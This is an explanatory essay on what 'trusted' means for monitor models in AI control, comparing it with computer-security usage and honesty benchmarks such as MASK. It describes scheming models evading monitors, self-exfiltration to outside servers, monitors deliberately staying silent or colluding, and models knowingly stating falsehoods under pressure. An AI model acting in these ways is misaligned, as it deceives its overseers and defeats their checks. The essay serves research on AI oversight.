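# What "trusted model" means in AI control, and why it does not imply honesty or competence

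## What makes a model "trusted"

AI control is a branch of AI safety research looking for safety measures that work even if the AI tries to subvert them. Researchers in the field plan for the possibility that a capable model is hostile, because current training methods cannot guarantee that its goals match what its developers intended. They do not claim that today's models are hostile. A common precaution is to have a second model check the first one's work. Developers call the checking model "trusted" when they assume that it is not scheming, which means covertly and deliberately pursuing goals they did not intend. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, so a trusted model can still be very bad at its task.

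*Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (Shlegeris, 2023) describes a typical set-up. A company runs a powerful model (GPT-6 in the example) as an agent that can type commands into a computer terminal. Before each command runs, a weaker model reads it and its context, and occasionally passes a command to a human. The powerful model is untrusted because nobody has ruled out that it is scheming. The weaker model and the humans are trusted, but the humans are slow and expensive, so the cheaper, weaker model does most of the reading.

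A checking model can work as a monitor or an editor. A monitor judges whether another model's outputs or actions are acceptable, often by giving each one a suspicion score. An editor rewrites outputs to remove suspected problems. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes trusted models that watch for trouble and that rewrite code when its suspicion score passes a threshold, in case it contains a backdoor (a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later). Shlegeris adds smaller duties, such as redacting information before the untrusted model sees it, or deciding which requests are safe to send to that model. Maths problems would be safer to send than requests for network configurations, where a bad answer could do far more damage.

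Scheming has a fairly strict definition in this literature. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and both conditions must hold. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the developers or deployers intend, and its pursuit is covert if the system conceals its aims, activities or abilities from the people overseeing it. A coding agent that deletes files against instructions and reports the deletion is misaligned, at least in that moment, but it is not scheming. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) applies much the same test to "egregious scheming", which requires both a misaligned objective and deliberate deception. Calling a model "not scheming" therefore rules out only this combination, and the model may still go wrong openly or unwittingly.

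The label also describes what developers know more directly than it describes the model. When a commenter asked Shlegeris what "trusted" covered, he replied that he mostly meant being sure that the model is not treating its developers as adversaries. An aligned model can therefore still be untrusted if it is capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming. *Untrusted monitoring is default, trusted monitoring is not* (Bostock, 2026) similarly describes a trusted model as one for which developers have strong evidence that it is not coherently pursuing long-term misaligned goals. Two companies could run identical copies of a model and label them differently if only one had collected the evidence.

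### Missing a problem and hiding it

In a 2024 post, *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*, the safety researcher Olli Järviniemi imagines a company that has a new model, Smart, do machine-learning research while another model, Weak, checks each action before it goes ahead. Suppose that Smart tries to copy itself to an outside server and Weak raises no alarm. This is a capability-based failure if Weak didn't recognise what Smart was doing, and a trust-based failure if Weak did recognise it but deliberately kept silent because it preferred that outcome. Järviniemi calls a model trustworthy if it is not trying to cause trust-based failures. He adds that such a model need not be perfect, and that its users still have every capability problem to solve.

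A monitor that stays silent on purpose and one that makes a mistake can look identical from the outside, since in both cases a bad action goes through and no alarm sounds. But the monitor that stays silent on purpose has probably worked out that its verdicts are part of a control scheme and that the case is real, not a test. It must also care about what happens after its current task. Järviniemi thinks such a monitor was probably already planning before deployment, while its developers were still testing it. A monitor can misread a line of code without doing any of this.

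The same distinction applies to the model doing the work. Smart may run the experiments the company wanted but accidentally introduce a bug in the code, or it may choose experiments whose results will mislead the people who read them. Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model missed a problem or ignored it, but the distinction is still useful, and other researchers draw it too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists "weak monitor" and "monitor–model collusion" separately among the ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. Calling a monitor trusted amounts to assuming that it will not collude, but it may still be too weak to catch problems.

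The two failures also have different causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. One of its examples of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Another is the AI system that took a sarcastic post for serious advice and recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.

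On this account, mistakes come from missing capability or information, whereas misalignment comes from training. Either the reward or the data encouraged the wrong behaviour, or the system learned a goal that fitted its training data but diverged from the intended goal in new situations. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making AI systems more capable, along with ordinary safety engineering such as staged deployment and automatic checks on actions. More capability would not correct a wrong goal, and could easily make it more dangerous.

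DeepMind's definition of misalignment doesn't quite match the line between trusted and untrusted models. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to cover any case where the reason for the harmful output lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't state that reason. Misalignment then includes statistical bias and sycophancy (shifting an answer towards what the listener seems to want) as well as scheming. For example, a monitor that approves bad code because its training rewarded agreeable answers is misaligned by this definition. It can still be a trusted model, because it has no plan and hides nothing. Calling a model trusted rules out scheming, but not other kinds of misalignment or mistakes.

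Shah and colleagues treat mistakes as a lesser worry because, they argue, standard engineering practice already makes severe accidents very unlikely when there is no adversary. That argument applies poorly to a monitor in a control scheme. Even if the monitor's mistakes are innocent, the model it reviews may be scheming, and a scheming model would need only one such mistake in the right place.

### Why weak models get the label

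Developers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internals. If they could, they could trust a strong model as readily as a weak one. Instead, they base their trust on a model's limited ability. Shlegeris starts by observing that scheming is difficult. A scheming model plays along with its developers while it waits for a chance to act against them (Shlegeris uses an older term, "deceptive alignment"). To succeed, it must understand its own situation and reason strategically about when to behave and when to stop.

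Developers can test for both skills. They could write a multiple-choice quiz on how an AI should go about betraying its developers, and add questions about the model's circumstances, such as what proportion of its code a human reads before it runs. They would train the model on part of the quiz and score it on the rest. Because the questions have known answers and the model is trained to give them, Shlegeris expects that feigning ignorance would be very hard. A model that still cannot do this kind of reasoning without writing out intermediate steps is very unlikely to be able to plot against its developers in practice. In 2023 he knew of no other reliable method for deciding whether a model might be deceptively aligned.

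A model earns trust on this kind of test by failing it, and more capable models are less likely to fail. Developers therefore end up able to vouch for their dumb models but not their smart ones. Redwood Research, where Shlegeris works, explains the label by saying that the easiest way to be sure an AI is not scheming is to note that it is "too dumb to pull that off".

The assumption that a model is unable to scheme needs evidence. A commenter on the 2023 post objected that a model trained by reinforcement learning could spread its planning over many steps, and Shlegeris agreed that his argument holds only if developers avoid giving models secret scratchpads. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports higher scheming rates in more capable models on average, with wide variation between tasks. However, the tests don't separate a model's ability to scheme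 from its inclination to do so.

Developers may also use the label less strictly in practice. Bostock expects tests of whether a model can be trusted to give unclear results, and he doubts that any company will want to announce that it cannot trust its own model. He thinks developers will mostly use strong models as monitors after trying them on planted test cases, and he describes such a monitor as a model that they trust for one task only. When developers do use the label in its usual sense, though, they apply it to the weaker model.

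The main way to reduce a model's mistakes is to make it more capable, but a trusted model is called trusted because it lacks capability. It must also review work that it often couldn't produce itself. Shlegeris guessed that by the time AI could make a laboratory's work ten times faster, the untrusted models would be roughly as intelligent as humans and the trusted models somewhat less so. Shah and colleagues assume that overseeing a more capable system is hard, and that it gets harder as the gap in capability widens.

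*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) gives an example of how elementary the resulting errors can be. The question concerns the populations of three towns, and the right answer is 12,000. A small model calculated three times 2,000 minus 500 as 550 instead of 5,500. It then failed to double the figure, misnamed one of the towns, and arrived at 1,550. The judge, also a weak model, gave this answer a score of 0.68 and accepted it. The answer was short, fluent, and in the expected format. The researchers chose the case as typical rather than at random, so it illustrates the problem but can't be used to measure it.

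*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. Its researchers suspected that a model that cannot fix an answer will also struggle to judge it. They showed a large model pairs of responses from a smaller one, one written with user feedback and one without. On questions where the large model could improve the response unaided, it correctly preferred the version written with feedback 87.7% of the time. Where it also needed the feedback, the figure fell to 72.2%. If that pattern holds for monitors, a weak monitor will be worst at judging work it could not have done itself.

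*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests models as judges of AI research agents, found that smaller judges with downloadable weights did poorly in most settings. Larger ones did better but were still unreliable. The strongest judge overall, GPT-5.3-codex, detected faults in the agents' use of tools with only 54.5% accuracy.

General weakness is only a rough guide to weakness at a particular job, however. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which two judges attempted the tasks they were to grade, three times each. On a task about intervals, the expensive frontier judge succeeded once, and its answers contained variants of the misconception behind a faulty solution it had praised. The cheaper judge solved the task every time and was not misled by the faulty solution. Three attempts is a tiny sample, but the shared misconception plausibly explains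 the praise, since a judge is unlikely to notice a misconception it holds itself. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compares standard capability scores with judging performance on three datasets and finds that no score consistently predicts which models judge well.

This evidence suggests that a weaker monitor is more likely to err, but developers cannot tell how much more likely until they test it on their own task. To address this shortfall, UK AISI's research agenda calls for training trusted monitors in narrow skills, such as spotting security vulnerabilities or handling an entire codebase at once, without increasing their capacity for scheming. Whether anyone can raise capability so selectively is an open question.

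### Counting a monitor's errors

Testing a monitor means counting two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor passes. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. The table gives invented results for 100 reviewed outputs, 20 of which were bad.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 14 | 6 | 20 |
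| Acceptable output | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The monitor passed 6 of the 20 bad outputs, a miss rate of 30%. It flagged 8 of the 80 acceptable ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. It was right about 86 of the 100 outputs, only 6 more than if it had passed everything.

The table doesn't show why the six bad outputs got through. The figures would be the same whether the monitor overlooked them or let them through on purpose. If the monitor is trusted, its developers assume that none of the six was deliberate, but that assumption alone gives them no reason to expect six misses rather than sixteen. Similarly, an editor can either leave a fault in place or change work that was fine and perhaps break it.

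Published studies do not always use these terms. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge accepts, which is a miss in the terms used here. A reader who thinks of a positive as an alarm would expect the opposite. Among the study's three best judges, roughly 60–65% of errors were misses. That figure is a share of all errors, not a miss rate. In the table above, misses account for only 6 of the 14 errors, but the miss rate is three times the false alarm rate because there were far fewer bad outputs than good ones.

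Many monitors produce a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the monitor flags an output. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs at the cost of more false alarms. To compare monitors without first settling on a threshold, researchers use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, with ties counting as half:

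AUROC = P(bad scores higher) + ½ × P(both score the same)

An AUROC of 1 means that every bad output scores above every acceptable one, and random scoring would achieve 0.5. If the monitor in the table has only two scores, flag and pass, its AUROC can be calculated by pairing each of the 20 bad outputs with each of the 80 acceptable ones, which gives 1,600 pairs. In 14 × 72 = 1,008 pairs, the monitor flagged the bad output and passed the acceptable one. In 544 it gave both the same score, and these ties count half, or 272. In the remaining 48 it flagged the acceptable output and passed the bad one. The AUROC is therefore (1,008 + 272) / 1,600, or 0.80.

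AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Bad outputs may be very rare in deployment. If the same monitor read 10,000 outputs, 10 of them bad, it would on average catch 7, miss 3 and raise 999 false alarms. A team with time for only 50 reviews would have to set the threshold much higher, and would then need to know how many of the 10 bad outputs still scored above it. That number can differ greatly between two monitors with the same AUROC.

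## The word "trusted" in computer security

Computer security had a technical meaning for "trusted" decades before AI control began. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the first chapter of his textbook, Anderson (2020) takes his definitions from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. A security policy is a short statement of how a system protects what matters. One of Anderson's examples requires two managers to authorise any transaction over $1 million. The software that checks for the second authorisation is trusted, even if it is full of bugs, because its failure would let one manager move the money alone.

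Anderson illustrates the difference with an NSA employee seen in an airport toilet stall selling key material (the secret values that encryption depends on) to a Chinese diplomat. Unless the agency authorised the sale, he is "trusted but not trustworthy". The security of the agency's secrets depends on him even while he is selling them. Discovering the sale would change the agency's opinion of him, but he would remain trusted in this sense until someone took away his access.

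The definitions cover any kind of failure, not only the treachery in the story. An employee who accidentally left the same keys in a taxi would also be trusted but not trustworthy.

### The trusted computing base

This sense of "trusted" comes from military computing. In 1972 James P. Anderson & Co. produced a study for the US Air Force that described a "reference monitor", an abstract gatekeeper that checks each attempt to reach data or programs against a list of what the user may do. Any real mechanism that played this part had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

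The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), often called the Orange Book, turned this idea into a grading scheme for computer systems. Its central term, the trusted computing base, means all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. Designers must build the base so that the policy holds whatever the rest of the system does. Secret files should stay secret even if a word processor outside the base is faulty or malicious.

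Designers therefore want as few trusted parts as possible. The Orange Book says the trusted base should be as simple as its functions allow, because each addition makes it harder to be confident that the base works in all circumstances. In the highest-graded systems, most components can be completely untrusted.

The Orange Book also describes "trusted subjects". The term comes from the Bell–LaPadula model, a mathematical treatment of military secrecy rules. One rule in the model prevents a program that is working with secret material from writing to less secret files, where people without clearance might read the material. A trusted subject is exempt from that rule, so the rule will not stop it from leaking secrets if it goes wrong.

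The same document also uses "trusted" as a term of approval. Its glossary defines a trusted computer system as one with sufficient integrity measures to process material at several levels of secrecy at once. A system is therefore called trusted because of its safeguards, while a component is trusted only because the policy depends on it. Both meanings were in official use by 1985, and they are easy to confuse.

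### Why the word misleads outsiders

In *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, Gollmann (2006) writes that trusted components were originally "those that can hurt you", while trustworthy ones came with evidence that they would not. Later uses blurred this distinction. Java programmers, for example, call code trusted if it runs with many privileges, and untrusted if it runs in a sandbox, a confined environment with few privileges. This fits the original meaning, since a flaw in privileged code can give an attacker control of the whole machine, but the name also suggests that the code is safe to rely on.

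Gollmann finds a similar shift in meaning at the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Its glossary defines "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehavior. This definition describes reliance, but the glossary then moves directly to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, as if the need to rely on these components were a reason to think them reliable.

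Gollmann does not object to a research field defining "trusted" as it likes, provided everyone in the field knows the definition. Researchers from neighbouring fields can cope if they take care. But a general audience will give the word its ordinary meaning, which is unlikely to match the technical one. He also points out that the word can suggest the wrong motive for a decision. A company may give a partner's staff access to only some of its files because they need only those files, but the restriction can look like distrust.

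He argues from examples and does not measure how often people are misled, but there is some evidence that the word confuses even specialists. The commenter who asked Shlegeris about it under *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, wondered whether it just meant "aligned". Shlegeris also had to explain that he was using "unaligned" in a special sense, for models that try to defeat safety measures to grab power.

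The word has also gained meanings since 2006, and *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three. Researchers who study how people use computers use it to mean a person's willingness to rely on a system without being sure of it. People in AI policy use it to mean qualities that auditors have checked, such as fairness and accountability. Security engineers use it to mean a formal relation that someone can prove. A policymaker who reads that a company uses a "trusted monitor" could reasonably assume that someone has audited the monitor.

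### Evidence of trustworthiness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Its *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) defines trust as a belief that something meets certain expectations and can be relied upon. That belief may or may not be justified. Trustworthiness is the demonstrated ability to satisfy those expectations, including under adverse conditions.

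NIST's online glossary lists nine definitions of *trustworthiness*, five of which are variants of "worthy of being trusted to fulfill whatever critical requirements may be needed". NIST attributes this wording to the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who had in mind requirements such as security, reliability and performance. Under this definition, a component is trustworthy only with respect to particular requirements. Somebody must first state those requirements and then show that the component meets them.

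Anderson's definition differs slightly from NIST's because it concerns only whether a component will fail. A component that will never fail, but that nobody has examined, is trustworthy by his definition but not by NIST's. NIST's definition is more practical for deciding whether to use a monitor, since that decision has to rest on evidence.

NIST also says that anyone deciding whether to trust something should consider what would happen if it did not perform, "whether due to incompetence, deficiency, or failure". For a monitor, the critical requirement might be to miss no more than 5% of the backdoors in a certain kind of code. Evidence that the monitor is not scheming is relevant to that requirement but is not enough to show that the monitor meets it.

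### Comparing the two senses

In computer security, the word "trusted" means that a system relies on a component, while in AI control it refers to an assumption about a model's motives. Either can be true without the other, as the table shows for a company that forbids any model from copying itself to an outside server.

| | Developers assume that the model is not scheming | Developers cannot rule out scheming |
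|---|---|---|
| **The model's failure can break the policy** | A weak model checks commands, most of which nobody else reads | A strong model does the same checking |
| **The model's failure cannot break the policy** | A weak model tidies the layout of reports, with no access to the network | A strong model writes commands, and an effective check stops any that break the policy |

Security engineers would call both models in the top row trusted, while AI control researchers would use the word for both models in the left column. The typical monitor is in the top left cell, so it is trusted in both senses. Neither sense implies that it is good at recognising a dangerous command.

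A model can lose one label and keep the other. If the company moves its weak model from checking commands to tidying reports, the model is no longer trusted in the security sense, although the model itself has not changed. If new tests suggest that the model could scheme, it loses the AI control label but remains trusted in the security sense until someone replaces it, because the policy still depends on it.

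A control scheme is meant to keep the strong model in the bottom right cell, where its failure cannot break the policy. In the Orange Book's terms, this means keeping the model out of the trusted computing base. How far this succeeds depends on the monitor. If the monitor misses 30% of harmful commands, the company still relies partly on the strong model not to issue any, so the "untrusted" model is partly trusted in the security sense.

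The monitor does much the same job as a reference monitor, but it cannot meet all three of the 1972 requirements. Although developers can protect it from tampering and route every command through it, they cannot analyse and test a language model completely, as they might a small piece of conventional code. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) responds by treating the language model as untrusted and giving the power to permit actions to a small trusted computing base that contains no language model.

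Other recent security papers draw the boundary in different places. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer interfaces, puts the model's parameters inside the trusted computing base because it assumes an attacker cannot modify them. It adds that this does not imply the model makes correct decisions when it reads untrusted material. *Right to History* (2026) puts all agents based on language models outside the base because they are non-deterministic, cannot be formally verified, and may produce arbitrary output. *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts anything an attacker can influence as untrusted, including model outputs. None of these criteria depends on whether the model is scheming. A small model that AI control researchers would readily trust as a monitor could be trusted under *Secure-CUA* and untrusted under *Right to History*.

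Computer security and AI control use the word "trusted" in conflicting ways even when describing insider threats, the danger they have most in common. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025), a talk by Shlegeris, treats AIs as potential insider threats. *AI Control*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likens the field's methods to the precautions organisations take against untrustworthy employees. To a security engineer, an insider is dangerous because he is trusted, but AI control researchers call the corresponding model untrusted.

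A personnel clearance is closer to what "trusted" means in AI control. The Department of Defense criteria require that a person be "determined to be trustworthy", meaning that the person holds a security clearance, before seeing classified information. A clearance is likewise a judgement people make from limited evidence, and it can be wrong, as it presumably was for Anderson's employee. It also doesn't certify skill, since an analyst with the highest clearance can still misread a satellite photograph.

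### Would another label help?

One possible replacement for "trusted" is "presumed non-scheming". A newcomer who reads that a trusted monitor approved some code may conclude that the code is probably fine. They would have less reason to conclude this if the monitor were described as "presumed non-scheming", and they might ask how good it was. The word "presumed" also makes clear that the absence of scheming is an assumption. "Untrusted" could become "possibly scheming", which is harder to mistake for a finding that the model is misaligned.

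The meaning of "scheming" is unsettled too. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a post for newcomers to AI safety, traces a change between late 2023 and late 2024. In the earlier use, a scheming model performed well in training to gain power later. Apollo Research then applied the word to models that, during a test, pursued a goal the researchers had given them in the prompt. The post's author thinks that scheming in the earlier sense requires a more capable model. A weak monitor could therefore be non-scheming by the 2023 definition and still scheme in a test like Apollo's, so a label based on the word would need its own definition.

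The new label might also be too narrow. In *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats*, Clymer (2025) argues that control evaluations should also cover dangers other than scheming, such as models that someone has corrupted through their training data. He proposes calling a model trusted if its behaviour in the evaluation represents its behaviour in deployment in all safety-critical respects, which "presumed non-scheming" could not express. Clymer's definition doesn't imply competence either. A monitor that misses 30% of attacks in both the evaluation and deployment could qualify, although the evaluation would have revealed the problem.

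Replacing "trusted" with "trustworthy" would cause more confusion. In *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*, Järviniemi already calls monitors trustworthy when they are merely loyal, but security engineers would expect a trustworthy monitor to work.

Any new term would also have practical drawbacks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) recommends that writers of internet standards use words in their plainest dictionary sense and prefer well-established terms. These two recommendations conflict for "trusted". A new label would be plainer, but readers would have to learn that it means the same as "trusted" in the existing AI control literature. Exact names can also be unwieldy. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris guesses that "control evaluations" was a mistaken choice of name and tentatively suggests "black-box plan-conservative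 control evaluations" instead.

An easier remedy is to keep the word and say what the model is trusted to do. A commenter on Clymer's post, who comes from risk management, argues that a model is only ever trusted to do something in particular. Developers might trust it not to write backdoored code, but not to protect sensitive data in a setting where users can manipulate it. In AI control, the full phrase would usually be "trusted not to scheme". This phrase doesn't cover the monitor's ability to find backdoors, which developers can assess separately by measuring its miss rate.

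## Why a model that does not scheme can still be dishonest

A model is honest if it says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Developers who call a monitor trusted assume only that it has no hidden aims, not that it will report what it finds. Honesty is separate from accuracy (believing what is true) and from competence (doing the task well). The monitors in the table all review code in which an AI agent has hidden a backdoor. Each monitor lacks only one of four properties: freedom from hidden aims, honesty, accuracy, and competence.

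| Property | Meaning | A monitor that lacks only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Not scheming | It does not covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend | It reports the backdoor truthfully, but only to keep its developers' confidence until it can help the agent escape |
| Honest | It says what it believes | It flags the backdoor and adds that it ran the test suite, though it knows that it only read the code |
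| Accurate | What it believes is true | It flags the backdoor but sincerely describes it as leaking passwords, when in fact it deletes files |
| Competent | It does the task well | It recognises the backdoor and reports it, but so slowly that the code is already running |

A model can lack any one of the four properties and still have the other three, so none of them follows from the rest. The scheming monitor counts as honest even though it is hiding a plan, because researchers mostly judge honesty by what a model states, not by what it leaves out. If its developers asked about its plans directly, it would have to confess, evade the question or lie.

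Failures can also occur together and conceal each other. Suppose a monitor must say whether a piece of code contains a backdoor, yes or no. Its answer will be wrong if it is mistaken but honest, or if it knows the truth and misreports it. If it is mistaken and also misreports its belief, the two faults cancel out and the answer is right. Let *a* be the probability that the monitor's belief is true and *h* the probability that it reports its belief, and assume that the two are independent:

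P(right answer) = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

A monitor with *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8 and a monitor with *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.9 both give the right answer 74% of the time, so a test that only counts right answers cannot distinguish them. Extra knowledge would improve the second monitor more, while the first needs training or instructions that stop it from misreporting what it already knows.

### Definitions of honesty and deception

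In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means that a system's statements match its beliefs, from truthfulness, which means that the system avoids stating falsehoods. An honest system with false beliefs is not truthful. They favour truthfulness as a standard for AI, partly because statements are easier to check against facts than against a system's beliefs.

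*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) defines an AI "lie" as a falsehood that some process has actively selected for, as training would if it rewarded a false but pleasing answer. Its broader category of "negligent falsehood" covers any false statement that was unacceptably likely to be false, if the system could feasibly have recognised this. A monitor might commit one by declaring ten thousand lines of code flawless after a superficial check, even if it did not know that the code was bad.

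Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. We usually explain human deception by what the deceiver wants and believes, but their definition requires neither desires nor beliefs, because they think it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have them. A monitor's single mistake would not count as deception, because it is not systematic. But if training had rewarded a monitor for pleasing programmers, and it regularly told them that their bad code was fine, it would count as deceptive whether or not it meant to mislead anyone. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), describes deception more narrowly, as causing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. This monitor fits that description less easily, since it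 is unclear what it gains.

Other researchers hold that lying requires intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) follows the philosopher James Mahon, who holds that a liar must believe the statement is false and intend the listener to believe it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying in almost the same way. Requiring intent usefully separates lies from hallucinations, which are fabrications that a model does not recognise as false, and from fiction, which nobody expects the reader to believe.

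Nobody can observe a language model's intent directly. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition but do not test for it. They write scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, treat the intent as part of the scenario, and measure whether the model contradicts its own belief. Park and colleagues anticipate this kind of argument and reply that debates over definitions will be little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs across society. That reply is persuasive for someone relying on a monitor, because the bad code gets through whether or not the monitor meant to deceive. Intent matters more for predicting what else the monitor might do.

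### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) contains 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues released 1,000 and kept back 500 to check for overfitting. Each example concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps.

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. It may, for instance, ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would prefer a different answer.
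2. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims they add two related questions, to see whether the answers fit together.
3. A second model works out what position each reply takes on the claim, and a program compares these positions.

A model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, as shown by its neutral answers. It is inaccurate if that belief is false. For example, a model that gives the right poverty rate when asked neutrally but a false one in a press statement is accurate but has lied. If it gives the same wrong figure both times, it is inaccurate but honest.

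The pressure to lie takes several forms. Scale Labs reports that 27% of the 500 private examples behind its *MASK* leaderboard privately give the model certain facts and a reason to tell the user something else. Another 20.6% concern widely known facts, and another 20.6% ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. The rest ask it to produce disinformation, stand by an earlier falsehood or invent statistics. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offer the model "new evidence", because a changed answer might then reflect a changed belief rather than a lie.

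Most of the models tested lied readily. Among ten prominent ones, Grok 2 had the highest rate, at 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest, at 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Highly capable models tended to answer more than 70% of the neutral questions accurately, so ignorance does not explain these results. Instructing models to be honest helped only partly, and raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, a small model, by 12.2%.

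The honesty score, 1 − P(Lie), is lenient. It does not count evasive replies as lies, nor any reply from a model whose neutral answers contradict one another, since that model has no stable belief to lie about. Scale Labs estimates that such cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses, depending on the model. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators defends this choice by arguing that a wholly evasive model has told no lies. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but a monitor that answered every question with "some reviewers might object" would get a perfect honesty score despite being useless.

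Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Honesty fell, with a correlation of −0.60. Trusted monitors are usually the weaker models, and the trend suggests only that such models are not obviously more inclined to lie under pressure. Part of the trend may come from the scoring, because smaller models fail the consistency check more often, and MASK does not count a response as a lie when no belief is found. The scoring is probably not the whole explanation, since the creator who commented on LessWrong says that the results look qualitatively similar without the no-belief examples.

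The measurement has some error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had replied to the pressure prompts, whether what it had said was true, with wording meant to take it out of any role it was playing. Its answer matched MASK's label in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. GPT-4o could therefore often identify its own false statements when it was no longer under pressure.

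### Results from 2026

Recent models from some companies score much better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview was honest on 95.4% of MASK prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 on 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 89.1%.

Honesty has not improved steadily, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports a lower honesty rate for Mythos 5.1 than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it toward false claims, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It recognised in its written reasoning that these claims were false but went along with them, partly because it judged the request to be "low-harm".

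The MASK failures are an example of dishonesty without any sign of scheming. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. That finding is not conclusive, because the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. But the MASK failures can be explained without a hidden plan, since the model stated a falsehood that its system prompt called for.

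The same model did better in Anthropic's automated audit, which puts models through a wide range of simulated conversations. There, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. It was less sycophantic and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A model's honesty evidently depends on the situation, so a good score in one setting may not carry over to another. For a monitor, the relevant setting is a review, where an inconvenient verdict may hold up someone's work.

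xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports a dishonesty rate of only 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. It would be a mistake to set these figures beside Grok 2's 63.0%. xAI uses a modified test, MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and its output shows that it is aware of this. The change addresses a real weakness in MASK, because an actor who delivers a false line is not lying. It also removes some of the cases that made earlier models look dishonest, and the published rates don't reveal how much of the difference comes from better behaviour.

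An independent replication suggests that developers' choices affect honesty at least as much as scale does. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* ran the public examples on seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with training compute, and most of the new models were at least as dishonest as the old trend predicted. But two were far more honest than predicted and also among the most accurate, so high capability and high honesty are evidently compatible. The paper also notes that MASK's prompts are adversarial, so its scores do not measure how often a model lies in ordinary use.

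### Is sycophancy dishonest?

Sycophancy can look just like the kind of lie that MASK measures. A model gives one answer, the user says they believe another, and the model switches. Researchers disagree about whether the model believes its new answer.

On one view, a model is dishonest when it agrees with a user despite knowing better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) calls this "sycophantic lying". It first asks models science and mathematics questions without any context and treats the answers as the models' true beliefs. It then repeats the questions with a short biography of the user, who might claim a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and propose a particular answer. If the model abandons its original answer for the user's, the paper counts this as a lie. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also avoids confusing sycophancy with ignorance, by analysing only questions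 that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

The opposing view is that the model may not have firmly believed its first answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty. If the model would have answered differently on another attempt, its first answer was closer to a guess than to a belief, so abandoning it is not very dishonest.

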